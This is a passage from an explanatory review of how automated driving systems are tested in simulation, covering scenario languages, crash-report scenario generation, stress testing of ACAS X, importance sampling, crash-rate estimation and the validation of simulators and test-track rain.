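ASAM, an industry standards body, publishes two scenario languages under the name OpenSCENARIO. In OpenSCENARIO XML, the engineer spells out each step, such as when the other car starts to change lanes and how fast. In OpenSCENARIO DSL, the engineer only states conditions, for example that the other car starts one lane to the left of the car being tested and ends in that car's lane, 10 to 20 metres ahead. Software then has to find runs that meet the conditions.

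Commercial tools do this. Bartocci and colleagues built RoadLogic, which they describe as the first open-source tool to do so. RoadLogic converts the description into a logic problem, and a solver works out a rough plan of which car is in which lane at each moment. A motion planner then turns the plan into paths that real cars could drive. A monitor compares the finished run with the original description and rejects the run if the two don't match.

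The researchers generated ten runs for each of seven descriptions, including following, overtaking and dodging an obstacle. All 70 runs matched their descriptions, and most took minutes to produce, but the runs for any one description were very similar because the solver tends to keep the previous plan and change its last step. When the researchers sampled the starting distances and other parameters instead, the runs varied much more, but some broke the description and some timed out, especially for an overtaking scenario in which the slower car had to keep its lane.

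One run met the overtaking description without being an overtake. The faster car started behind the slower one in the middle lane and finished ahead of it in the left lane, but the slower car had also moved to the left lane. The run still counted because the description didn't require the slower car to stay in the middle lane. A team that only counts successful runs would have recorded overtaking as covered, so someone should look at a sample of the runs.

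### Scenarios from crash reports

California requires companies that test automated cars to report their crashes, and each report includes a short written account. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn these accounts into OpenSCENARIO files. The researchers collected 387 reports and dropped the rear-end collisions, which left 180. After grouping similar crashes and removing the simplest, they had 33 seed scenarios.

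The language model identified the type of road user correctly in 97.6% of cases and the position in 87.8%. The position errors often occurred because the report was vague. The researchers corrected the errors in both type and position by hand. All 33 seeds then ran in the simulator, and 31 matched their reports. In the other two, the road users moved at the wrong moment.

The researchers next varied the seeds by changing speeds, weather, traffic lights and vehicle types and by adding obstacles. This produced 4,373 files in 1,519 distinct categories. They ran 1,832 of them on Autoware, an open-source driving system, and recorded 1,788 unexpected behaviours. Nearly two thirds of these were jerky or abrupt driving, 179 were collisions, and in 185 cases the car failed to set off.

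These results are useful to Autoware's programmers because the researchers could compare each scenario with its parent to see which added element caused the trouble. They also traced some of the behaviours to specific defects in the code. The results don't give a crash rate, because the variations don't follow the frequencies of real traffic. For instance, where a report gave no speed, the researchers set cars to 6 m/s, about 22 km/h. The seeds come from crashes of earlier automated cars in California, so a weakness specific to a new network will appear only if a variation happens to trigger it. Whether generated scenarios are realistic enough to trust is a separate question about the simulator.

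### What full coverage leaves out

Teams usually report the completeness of a scenario set as coverage. This may be the share of listed events they have tested or, if they divide each parameter into intervals, the share of intervals tested. Testing every combination of values soon becomes impossible, since twelve attributes with five values each give 244 million combinations. A common compromise is to test every pair of values. The same twelve attributes give 1,650 pairs, which a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover, but those runs can miss a failure that needs three particular values at once.

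Zhao and colleagues object that the division into intervals is arbitrary, and in the cut-in scenario this choice can hide a failure. Suppose the team tests all 140 combinations of speed differences from 2 to 14 m/s in steps of 2 and gaps from 5 to 100 metres in steps of 5. At a difference of 10 m/s, the system under test fails only for gaps between 11.8 and 12.3 metres. The nearest tested gaps are 10 metres, where the UN rule excuses a collision, and 15 metres, where the system stops in time. The tests at the other speed differences also find no failures. The team can therefore report 100% coverage and no failures for a system that breaks the rule.

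A finer grid would find that fault, but not one that depends on an attribute nobody listed. The EU's example table has an entry for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk but none for what they wear. A team could test every row of the table at dusk, with every pedestrian in a light jacket, and still release the network that misses pedestrians in dark coats. Coverage is the percentage of the team's own list that it has tested, so an assessor learns more from how the team found the entries, and which ones it added after surprises on the road, than from the percentage.

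### When to stop

Zhao and colleagues make the more basic objection that scenario testing has no rule for when to stop. Coverage cannot provide one because it only measures which situations the team has tried, so the probability of a crash is unknown even at 100% coverage.

They also question whether scenario testing is always better at finding the faults that matter. Their model compares drawing tests at random from everyday driving with dividing the same number of tests equally among the scenario types. In an invented example, there are 10,000 tests and 100 scenario types, and a fault affects only one type.

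| | Rare fault | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving encounters in the affected type | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Chance of failure in such an encounter | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that 10,000 random tests find the fault | 1% | 86% |
| Chance that 100 tests of each type find it | 63% | 10% |

Scenario testing is much better at finding the rare fault, but the common fault causes 200 times as many failures on the road. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of IBM software in which over 60% of faults were so rare that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years. A team can fix many such faults without making its product much safer.

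The comparison is a little unfair to scenario testers, because a team that knew one type made up a fifth of all encounters would be unlikely to give it only 1% of the tests. The model also assumes that a repair removes the fault and introduces no new one, which is optimistic for a retrained network. But the main objection still holds, because a team that doesn't know how often each type of encounter occurs cannot tell which faults matter most or how much risk remains.

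Scenario databases are meant to supply those frequencies. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how this works at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Vehicles record many kilometres of ordinary traffic, and software extracts the scenarios, so the team knows how often cut-ins occur and with what gaps and speeds. Simulation then provides the probability of a crash and the likely injuries. With these, the frequency-weighted sum over the whole ODD can account for severity and have a confidence interval.

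This sum includes collisions that a pass criterion does not count as failures. Under the distributions assumed for the cut-in, about six in a thousand cases have a TTC below the UN limit. These cases are several times as common as the outright failures, and the impacts are often harder, so they probably account for most of the injuries.

A team could also use the sum to decide when to stop. Zhao and colleagues think this decision should depend on how much remaining risk the assessor will accept. The European Commission mentions one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing a system to market, so a team could stop when the upper end of its estimate falls below that figure.

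The estimate is only as complete as the database, and a single database usually covers one region or country. The EU-funded project SUNRISE built a common access point for searching several databases at once. Its successor, SYNERGIES, is developing measures of how well the combined results cover an ODD. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe these measures as work in progress.

The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the number of types that appear exactly once in a collection to estimate what the collection is missing. If 10,000 recorded encounters include 50 types seen only once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. A team can watch this figure fall as it collects more data, but the figure depends on how the database defines a type. If the labels have no field for clothing, a pedestrian in a dark coat counts as a type the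 team has already seen thousands of times.

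## Finding failures and estimating crash rates in simulation

A team can use a simulator and a set of scenarios to look for failures so that engineers can fix them, or to estimate how often failures would occur on the road. People often confuse the two because both involve running many simulations and counting crashes.

Suppose a team favors difficult scenarios in its simulator and gets 200 collisions in 1,000 pedestrian crossings at dusk. It has plenty of failures to study, but the 20% collision rate overstates how often the car would hit pedestrians, because the team chose most of those crossings for their difficulty. If another team samples a million crossings at their real-world frequencies and sees one collision, it gets only a very rough estimate of the collision rate and has one failure to debug.

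Bayesian optimisation and adaptive stress testing search for failures, while plain random simulation and importance sampling estimate crash rates. Importance sampling also finds some failures in the process. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that neither stress testing nor rate estimation provides guarantees, because neither covers every possible case. Mathematical proof can, but only under assumptions about how aircraft and pilots behave.

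### Searching with Bayesian optimisation

A detailed simulation can take minutes, so a team has good reason to choose each run carefully. In Bayesian optimisation, the results so far determine the next run. For a car that cuts in on a motorway, with the speed difference and the gap as parameters, the procedure is as follows:

1. The team chooses a score that rises as a run gets more dangerous.
2. It runs a few well-spread combinations. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, give a rule of thumb of two to five such runs per parameter, so up to ten here.
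3. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores. For every untested combination, the model provides a predicted score and an uncertainty, which grows with distance from the tested combinations.
4. An acquisition function picks the next run, favouring combinations with a high predicted score or a large uncertainty.
5. The team runs that combination, refits the model and returns to step 4 until it has used up its budget.

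If the score is just the impact speed, the search will concentrate on cars that cut in 5 metres ahead at a speed difference of 15 m/s, where the UN rule excuses a collision. In the earlier cut-in example, the failures that broke the rule occurred within a range of gaps only half a metre wide. The search has a chance of finding that range only if the team scores excused collisions as harmless.

Awasthi and colleagues tried the method on software that plans how to follow or overtake a slower car on a two-lane highway. The planner was conventional, not learned, but the search treats either kind as a black box. They first ran all 1,331 combinations in a grid of two speeds and a starting distance. The car left the road in 56 of them, and in another 52 the planner could not find a path at the start. They then gave the search up to 150 runs to find one example of each failure.

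The search found both failure types in fewer than 100 runs on average when it used Thompson sampling, an acquisition function that balances exploring and refining. A greedier function picks the run most likely to produce a worse result than any so far. When the score was the car's sideways displacement, this function missed one of the two failure types in five out of ten searches because it kept testing close to the first failure it found.

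Awasthi and colleagues report that Bayesian optimisation needed one to two orders of magnitude fewer runs than the full grid. But each failure type filled about 4% of the grid, so picking combinations at random would also have found both types after about 37 runs on average. In 150 random runs, the chance of missing a given type is about 1 in 400. In a larger version with six parameters, the car left the road in almost a third of all runs, so nearly any method would have found failures. Bayesian optimisation should be more useful when failures are much rarer, but the researchers did not test that.

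### Adaptive stress testing and ACAS X

A few starting values are enough to specify a cut-in. A conflict between two aircraft lasts most of a minute, and either pilot can turn, climb or change speed at any moment, so the number of possible sequences is enormous. Adaptive stress testing searches these sequences for the most likely one that ends in failure.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, whose decision tables researchers have tried to compress into neural networks. ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners have carried since the 1990s. Both tell pilots to climb, descend or level off, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The tests searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

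At each second of a simulated encounter, the algorithm picks a manoeuvre for each pilot. A statistical model built from American radar tracks supplies the probability of that manoeuvre. The score for the whole encounter is

score = Σ log p(manoeuvre) + (R if the encounter ends in a failure, −d if not)

where R is a fixed bonus and d is the smallest distance between the aircraft. The penalty d draws the search towards closer and closer passes until it finds a failure. After that, only the probabilities matter. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest score is also the most probable one. For example, a failure that needs two manoeuvres with probabilities of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 beats one that needs a single manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

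Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm also used for board games, maximises the score. It keeps a tree of the manoeuvres it has tried. In each round it follows promising branches, with a bonus for those it has rarely visited, then adds a new manoeuvre and completes the encounter at random. Finally, it updates the value of every branch it used. Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds per two-aircraft encounter.

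The US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, so the researchers could not save its internal state partway through an encounter and return to it. Instead, they controlled the seeds of the simulator's random numbers. An encounter unfolds the same way each time it runs with the same seeds, so the algorithm could return to any point by replaying the encounter from the start. A tester can use the same method on driving software whose source code is secret.

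The search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of 100 two-aircraft starting positions. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. In several cases the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so an aircraft that ACAS X had told to climb began its climb from below the other. With three aircraft, the search found one from 25 of 100 starting positions. Some of these failures occurred because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. Each received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three ended up flying towards each other at the same vertical rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

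The 18% is the success rate of a search that began from positions the researchers chose because they were likely to lead to trouble, so it doesn't measure the risk of flying with ACAS X. To estimate that risk, the developers used random encounters from the radar-based model. In about 6 million of them, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X. These probabilities are per close encounter, and most flights never have one.

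Lee and colleagues also ran the two systems side by side, with the same random seeds, and rewarded the search for finding cases where only one failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 10 that led to a failure only with ACAS X and 22 that led to a failure only with TCAS. They call it reassuring that this result agrees with the random simulations, but the counts depend on which situations the algorithm explored, so they are weak evidence about failure rates. The comparison is more useful for catching regressions. A team could run a retrained driving network alongside its predecessor and search for situations where only the new one fails.

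When a search finds no failures, the team can't tell whether the system is safe from that starting position or the algorithm missed one. The simulated pilots always obeyed and the sensors had no noise, so the search could not find failures caused by a confused pilot or a bad altitude reading.

### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw scenarios at their real frequencies, run them and divide the failures by the runs. If P is the probability of failure in one run, the relative error after n runs is

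√((1 − P) / (nP))

Estimating a failure probability P with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/P simulation runs. If the car fails once in a million runs, that is 100 million runs, which would contain about 100 failures. At a minute each, the runs would take one computer 190 years.

Importance sampling gets the failures sooner by drawing dangerous scenarios too often and then correcting for it. Let x be a concrete scenario and p(x) its frequency in real traffic, and let 1(fail) be 1 if the car fails and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is then

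P = ∫ 1(fail) p(x) dx

Now let q(x) be the frequency with which the team chooses to test each scenario. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

P = ∫ 1(fail) [p(x) / q(x)] q(x) dx = E_q[1(fail) p(x) / q(x)]

E_q is the average over scenarios drawn from q. In practice, the team draws scenarios from q, gives each failed run a weight of p(x)/q(x) and each successful run a weight of zero, and averages the weights.

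Suppose one dusk crossing in 1,000 involves a pedestrian in a dark coat, and the team puts a dark coat in half of its tests. Each dark-coat run then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the car hits 5 pedestrians in 1,000 runs, all in dark coats, the estimated crash rate is 5 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000 dusk crossings.

Suppose the team finds a q under which a tenth of all runs end in the one-in-a-million failure, and all the failures have equal weights. Each weight is then P/0.1, or one in 100,000, and the only uncertainty is in the share of runs that fail. That share has a relative standard error of √(0.9 / 0.1n), which is 10% when n is 900. These 900 runs contain about 90 failures, while the 100 million plain runs contain about 100. With either method, the standard error is about 10%, so a 95% confidence interval would extend about 20% on each side of the estimate.

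In practice, the weights vary. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes the perfect q, which draws only failures, in proportion to their real frequencies. Every weight would then equal P, and a single run would give the exact answer, but building this q requires knowing P. The paper approximates it with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of scenarios, keeps the most dangerous few percent, shifts q towards them and repeats. On a simulated highway, this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, a much smaller gain than the hundred-thousandfold saving in the idealised example.

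### A failure type that the estimate misses

The formula is correct only if q gives some chance to every scenario in which the car can fail. In practice, a very small chance is as bad as none. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a case with two kinds of failure, which the invented numbers below illustrate.

Let x be how late a pedestrian steps into the road, normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average. The car hits anyone who steps out very late (x ≥ 4.75), because it can no longer stop. It also hits anyone who steps out very early (x ≤ −4.5), because its tracking software has dropped them by the time it arrives.

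| Pedestrian | Probability of a hit | What the team's test finds |
|---|---|---|
| Steps out very late | 1.0 in a million | 1.0 in a million |
| Steps out very early | 3.4 in a million | Nothing |
| Total | 4.4 in a million | 1.0 in a million, with a relative error of about 7% |

The team knows only about the late pedestrians, so it draws x from a normal distribution centred on 4.75. After 1,000 runs, the calculated error is small, but the true probability is more than four times the estimate. More runs will only make the wrong answer look more precise. An early pedestrian would appear in about one run in 10²⁰, so no team will ever see one. The formula still holds on average, but only because such a run would have a weight of more than a hundred trillion.

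If the team had known about both failures, it could have centred half of its runs on each. Arief and colleagues also propose a safeguard for teams that do not know all the failures. They train a classifier to mark out a region of scenarios that contains every failure and perhaps some harmless cases, then estimate the probability of the whole region. This estimate may be too high but should not be too low. The guarantee requires, roughly, that making a failing scenario more extreme never makes it safe, which is hard to establish for a neural network.

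Missing a failure type doesn't always matter. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that the usual demand to cover every failure region is stricter than necessary. In the example, if the car hit only those early pedestrians at −6 or less, they would contribute about one in a billion to the crash rate, and leaving them out would change it by 0.1%. But the team can't know that a failure type is negligible before finding it, so it makes sense to search first, from many starting points, and then give each failure type a share of the runs used for the estimate.

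### From dense reinforcement learning to a two-part test

Importance sampling gets harder in ordinary traffic, where dozens of road users act at every moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated drivers around the tested car to create danger. Such training normally works poorly because most of the data is uneventful, so they removed the uneventful stretches and trained only on the critical moments. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, gives the example of a driver running a red light. The method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

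The Michigan group has since used this work to build a test for outside assessors to use. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version. In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues published a revised version in two parts under the same title. *Part I* describes the method, and *Part II* reports the results.

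The first half of the assessment, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For each skill, the researchers calculate how hard the car would have to brake in each possible case and compare that with human braking in recorded traffic. They leave out trivial cases and those that would require harder braking than they observed in people, and they test more cases where the risk is high. The car drives each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

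The second half, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate. The car drives laps through simulated traffic in TeraSim, the group's open-source simulator. The simulated drivers make human mistakes, such as briefly ignoring a neighbouring vehicle, and the researchers adjusted how often they make these mistakes to match real crash statistics. The simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

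At each time step, the software takes every manoeuvre that a nearby driver might make next and multiplies the probability that a person would make it by the chance that it would cause a crash. It then picks the most dangerous driver and makes that driver's risky manoeuvres more frequent, while everyone else drives normally. Suppose people run a certain red light once in 100,000 approaches and the test makes a driver run it once in ten. Each resulting crash then counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash.

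The group tested Autoware.Universe, a version of the open-source driving system that Ji and colleagues had used for their crash-report scenarios. It passed 6 of the 14 skills. These are some of the results:

| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Make an unprotected left turn | 91 | 3% | Fail |
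| Respond to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle in its lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 33 | 79% | Fail |

Over about 3,500 laps, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed faults the researchers had not been looking for. Autoware sometimes got stuck after steering around a car at a small roundabout, a bug its developers then fixed. It also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

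The crash rate excludes perception failures, such as a network missing people in dark coats, because the simulation bypassed the perception software and gave Autoware the true position of every road user. Autoware also crashed so often that plain simulation would have needed only about 33,000 miles to collect 100 crashes, compared with about 33 million for a car as safe as a human driver. The result therefore shows little about how precisely the method can measure the crash rate of a safe system.

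The choice of risky manoeuvres could also hide failures. The software uses a model of a human driver to predict crashes because it has no access to the tested car's inner workings. If a manoeuvre is harmless to a human driver but the tested car mishandles it, the test will not make it more frequent, and it may never come up. Liu and colleagues include some ordinary behaviour to reduce this problem, but 3,500 laps contain few manoeuvres that are rare in ordinary traffic.

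Liu and colleagues state a confidence level for each passed skill, but in their cut-in example they also assume that a passed case has no hidden failures around it. Thirty-six cut-ins without a collision could easily miss a strip of failures half a metre wide.

The group also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, on the Mcity track. It passed all ten cases, five for each of two skills. Liu and colleagues present this as showing that the test works on a commercial car, and ten cases cannot establish much more. Even if the cases had been a random sample, a car that fails a quarter of the time would have had about a 6% chance of passing them all.

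### How much a repair reduces the risk

After a search, engineers have a list of failures and have to decide what to fix first. The number of times each failure came up is a poor guide. Suppose 1,000 importance-sampling runs produce 100 failures of two types:

| Failure type | Failed runs | Weight of each | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes late for a queue of cars | 10 | 90 in a million | 0.90 in a million |
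| Misjudges a motorcycle going the wrong way | 90 | 1 in a million | 0.09 in a million |

Fixing the late braking would remove 91% of the risk, compared with 9% for the motorcycle problem, which accounts for 90% of the failures on the list. The team should run more tests of the late braking before fixing it, because an estimate from ten failures is rough.

The same arithmetic applies to a long list of very rare failures. Suppose a car crashes once per million miles, three common failures cause 90% of the crashes, and a thousand rare ones share the remaining 10%. Repairing 500 of the rare ones reduces the crash rate by 5%. If those repairs also make the common failures 6% more frequent, the car crashes slightly more often than before. Betschinske and colleagues call the risk in a single scenario microscopic and the average risk across all driving macroscopic. The 500 repairs each remove a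 microscopic risk, but together they hardly change the macroscopic risk.

The ACAS X team faced this choice with aircraft that fly level and then suddenly swerve towards each other as they pass. ACAS X could handle more of these cases if it warned pilots earlier, but it would also warn them in many harmless encounters, and pilots who get too many false warnings stop trusting the system. Lee and colleagues judged such swerves extremely unlikely, and even less likely than their model predicted, because the model left out the earlier traffic alerts that pilots receive.

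Adaptive stress testing helps a team prioritize failures because it searches for the most likely failure sequence, but that sequence may not belong to the most common type of failure. A type that can happen in a million slightly different ways may cause more crashes than a type with a single, more probable sequence. The team therefore needs to estimate the total rate of each type.

Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testers should not concentrate on rare edge cases. The study's finding is a good reason to test ordinary driving first, although a crash on an ordinary road can still have an unusual cause, such as someone wearing a dark coat.

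A failure that is very rare per mile can still be the most important one to fix. The dusk fleet kills only pedestrians in dark coats, so fixing that one weakness would prevent every death it causes.

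## Checking that the simulator can be trusted

A team that ranks failures by how often they would happen on the road relies on its simulator to reproduce them, but sometimes the simulator can't. For example, the Michigan simulation bypassed Autoware's perception software, so no run could show that software failing to detect a pedestrian.

### False confidence and false alarms

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two harms from an inaccurate simulator. If the simulated world is easier than the real one, the system passes tests that it would fail on the road, which gives the team false confidence. If the simulated world is harder, or unrealistic in some other way, the system fails tests that it would pass on the road, and engineers respond to these false alarms by looking for faults that don't exist.

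Suppose a team could run the same 10,000 scenarios in simulation and in reality. The system fails in 200 of the real runs. The simulator reproduces 120 of those failures and adds 60 that don't happen in reality.

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 120 | 60 (false alarms) | 180 |
| Passes in simulation | 80 (false confidence) | 9,740 | 9,820 |
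| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Simulation and reality agree in 98.6% of the scenarios, but a simulator that never predicted a failure would agree in 98%. The failure rates are also close, at 1.8% in simulation and 2.0% in reality, because the 60 false alarms offset most of the 80 missed failures. If engineers repair the 120 failures that the simulator reproduced and correct the simulator to remove the false alarms, the system will no longer fail in simulation but will still fail in 80 scenarios in reality.

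False alarms tend to be found because someone investigates them. The missed failures are among 9,820 passes that nobody has a reason to check. If the team repeats 100 of those passes on a track, picked at random, it has a 44% chance of finding no failures. It would need to repeat about 370 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. It will probably do better by picking close calls, such as runs where the car stopped just short of the pedestrian. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to publish all four counts from paired tests like these, and to separate borderline scenarios from routine ones.

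### The six parts of the reality gap

Lambertenghi and colleagues list six parts of a test set-up, any of which can differ from reality. The differences below are invented examples for a car driving at 50 km/h towards the pedestrian at dusk.

| Part | What it covers | Possible difference | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road, weather, light | The simulated street is brighter than a real one at that hour | False confidence |
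| Actors | Other road users | The simulated pedestrian walks on where most people would step back | False alarm |
| Perception | Sensors and their data | The simulated image has no noise, so the dark coat stands out | False confidence |
| Localization | The car's estimate of its position | The software receives the exact position, but the real estimate is 30 cm off | False confidence |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes, tyres | The real brakes respond 0.2 seconds later, which adds 2.8 m | False confidence |
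| Control computer | Hardware and driving software | The real computer runs 0.1 seconds late under load, which adds 1.4 m | False confidence |

How much a simulator error matters depends on how close the scenario is to the limit. In the earlier cut-in example, at a speed difference of 10 m/s, the system broke the UN rule only for gaps between 11.8 and 12.3 metres. If the simulator starts braking 0.05 seconds too early, the system appears to need a gap of only 11.75 metres, and the simulation misses every failure at that speed difference. The same error would not change the result for a gap of 15 metres.

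An error in the simulator does harm only if it changes how the car behaves and that change alters the test verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for evidence of both effects. People cannot judge the first by eye when the car uses learned components, because a neural network can respond differently to a real and a synthetic image that look the same to a person. A more realistic picture can also leave the car's behaviour unchanged.

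### What 235 studies measured

To find out what researchers had tested, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched a database of scientific literature in May 2026 for work published since 2018. The search returned 4,195 publications, which three reviewers narrowed down to 235 peer-reviewed studies that measure or reduce the reality gap in tests of driving systems.

About 76% of the studies try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, for example with a better lidar model, and the other 24% only measure it. Of all the studies, 36% focus only on perception and 22% only on the scenario. None has localization as a main subject, though seven include it among their targets. About 94% report a validation or measurement procedure, and 132 studies compare simulation directly with matching real data. But 15 propose a way to reduce the gap without substantively testing whether it works.

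Most of the measurements come early in the chain from simulator error to verdict. Sensor or perception measures appear in 107 studies and measures of driving behaviour in 96, but only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions. Following an error in the camera image through the car's behaviour to a crash would require all three kinds of measure. The reviewers, who count vehicle dynamics as a fourth kind, found 61 studies that use at least two, nine that use at least three and three that use all four.

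Even those nine may not have traced the connection, and the reviewers say they cannot tell from their data how many studies did. The number is probably very small among published studies. Companies may have done more that the review missed, since its search left out industrial reports.

Lambertenghi and colleagues cite three studies that compared simulators as evidence that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, and that these results can also differ from reality. In *Mind the Gap!*, another study they cite, Stocco and colleagues compared a small-scale physical car with its digital twin, a virtual copy of it. Failures found in simulation carried over only partly to the physical car. Some simulators also give different outcomes when a tester repeats the same run, which makes the gap between simulation and reality harder to measure.

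Using two simulators helps only if their errors differ. If each independently misses 40% of the real failures, they will both miss the same 16%, or 32 of the 200 in the example. If they use the same flawed camera model, they may both miss the same 80. A team that investigates every failure that either simulator reports must also sort through two sets of false alarms.

### The credibility procedure

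Regulators ask manufacturers to establish simulation credibility, meaning documented grounds for trusting a simulator's results for one stated purpose. The European Commission sets out how to do this in its regulation on fully automated vehicles, and the Commission's March 2026 amendment left that part unchanged. UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, includes credibility principles in Annex 5. For automated driving, UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requires virtual, track and real-world testing, and GRVA's draft guidance covers credibility frameworks for simulation.

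Under the EU rules, a team starts by stating the purpose and limits of the simulator. For example, the purpose might be to show that a car travelling at up to 50 km/h on dry roads stops for pedestrians who cross at dusk. The team explains the assumptions behind the models and how accurate the models need to be. It also considers how much harm a wrong result could do, because a tool that helps decide whether a car is safe around pedestrians needs a fuller assessment than one that only draws graphs.

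The team then has to store every version of the simulator that produces data for certification and be able to trace each result to a version. If a model includes chance, such as a pedestrian who sometimes hesitates, the team must be able to repeat a run exactly. It must also record which data it used for calibration and validation. The manufacturer has to document the training of the people who validate and use the simulator, since someone who doesn't know its limits can easily misread a result.

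Verifying the code means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, whether or not those equations describe the world well. Engineers compare simple cases with exact solutions, look for inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour and estimate numerical errors. Suppose the simulation advances in steps of 0.05 seconds and braking starts one step late. At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the gap between the cars shrinks by an extra half metre. The cut-in system broke the rule over a range of gaps no wider than that, so the error could change the verdict. The engineers should shorten the steps until the verdicts stop changing. They also vary each parameter slightly to see which ones, perhaps tyre grip and brake delay, affect the results most.

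The team can now validate the simulator by comparing its results with physical runs. It can test a single model, such as the camera model, or the whole simulation chain, using measures such as detection rates, speeds over time or the moment when braking starts. The European Commission sets no general accuracy threshold. The manufacturer chooses the tolerance and has to justify it for the simulator's intended use, so an assessor has no standard figure to check the match against.

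Suppose the team makes 30 emergency stops from 50 km/h on a dry track and repeats each one in simulation. On average, the real car travels 1.2 metres further than the simulated one before stopping, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. An extra brake delay of less than a tenth of a second would explain the average difference. The team can add that delay to the model, but must then validate the model with new track runs, because a model tuned to the original 30 stops will naturally match them.

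Next, the team quantifies the remaining uncertainty. The European Commission requires manufacturers to estimate how uncertainty in the models' inputs, parameters and structure affects the results, and to add safety margins where necessary. Suppose the corrected model is right on average, but the differences between simulated and real stopping distances have a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. A margin of two standard deviations is then 1.6 metres. If a simulated car stops 1 metre short of the pedestrian, the result is inconclusive, and the team should repeat the scenario on a track. More simulated runs would not resolve the question because they would contain the same modelling errors.

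Paired runs can also improve an estimate of the failure rate. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention a method that does this with control variates, which use the simulated results to reduce the noise in the physical ones. With the simulator from the first table, 1,000 paired runs would give an estimate about as precise as 1,600 physical runs alone, provided the team had run enough simulations to know the simulated failure rate almost exactly. The gain is modest because this simulator misses so many failures, and it would be larger with a better one.

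Finally, the team has to justify extrapolating to conditions it hasn't tested physically, as UN guidelines also recommend. Test stops from 30 and 50 km/h support a claim about stops from 40 km/h, because engineers understand how stopping distance changes with speed, but they don't support a claim about wet roads. For a neural network that processes camera images, extrapolating even to slightly different conditions may be unjustified. A close match between simulation and physical tests for pedestrians in light coats at dusk doesn't show that the simulator renders dark coats correctly.

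The manufacturer puts all of this into a "simulation handbook", which the approval authority can audit. The authority can also carry out its own physical tests. EU approval cannot be based on simulation alone, because the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of track and road tests. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings, combines virtual tests with physical checks but allows idealised perception in the virtual tests. A car could therefore score well even if its network misses people in dark coats, unless a physical check happened to include a dark coat.

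### Artificial rain and real rain

Physical simulations also need to be validated against real data. Test tracks use sprinklers to test how well sensors work in rain, and testers usually describe the conditions by the sprinkler setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from CARISSMA, a German facility, where a setting of 50 mm/h produced only about 31 mm/h. A developer whose car passes a test there at the 50 mm/h setting may think that its sensors can handle much heavier rain than they were tested in.

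Xia and colleagues tested a sprinkler system over a single-lane track at its drizzle setting. They measured the rain at 45 points along five parallel lines, in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. A laser instrument counted the drops and recorded their sizes and speeds. The average rainfall ranged from 6.4 mm/h on one line to 15.8 mm/h on another, and even the lower figure is far more than drizzle.

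The drops were also unrealistic. In natural rain, larger drops generally fall faster, but the sprinklers produced many small, slow ones. To measure the difference, the researchers used more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain from Zhengzhou, China. They compared the mix of drop sizes and speeds at each point with the mix in natural rain of the same intensity, then gave each point a realism score, with 1 as a perfect match.

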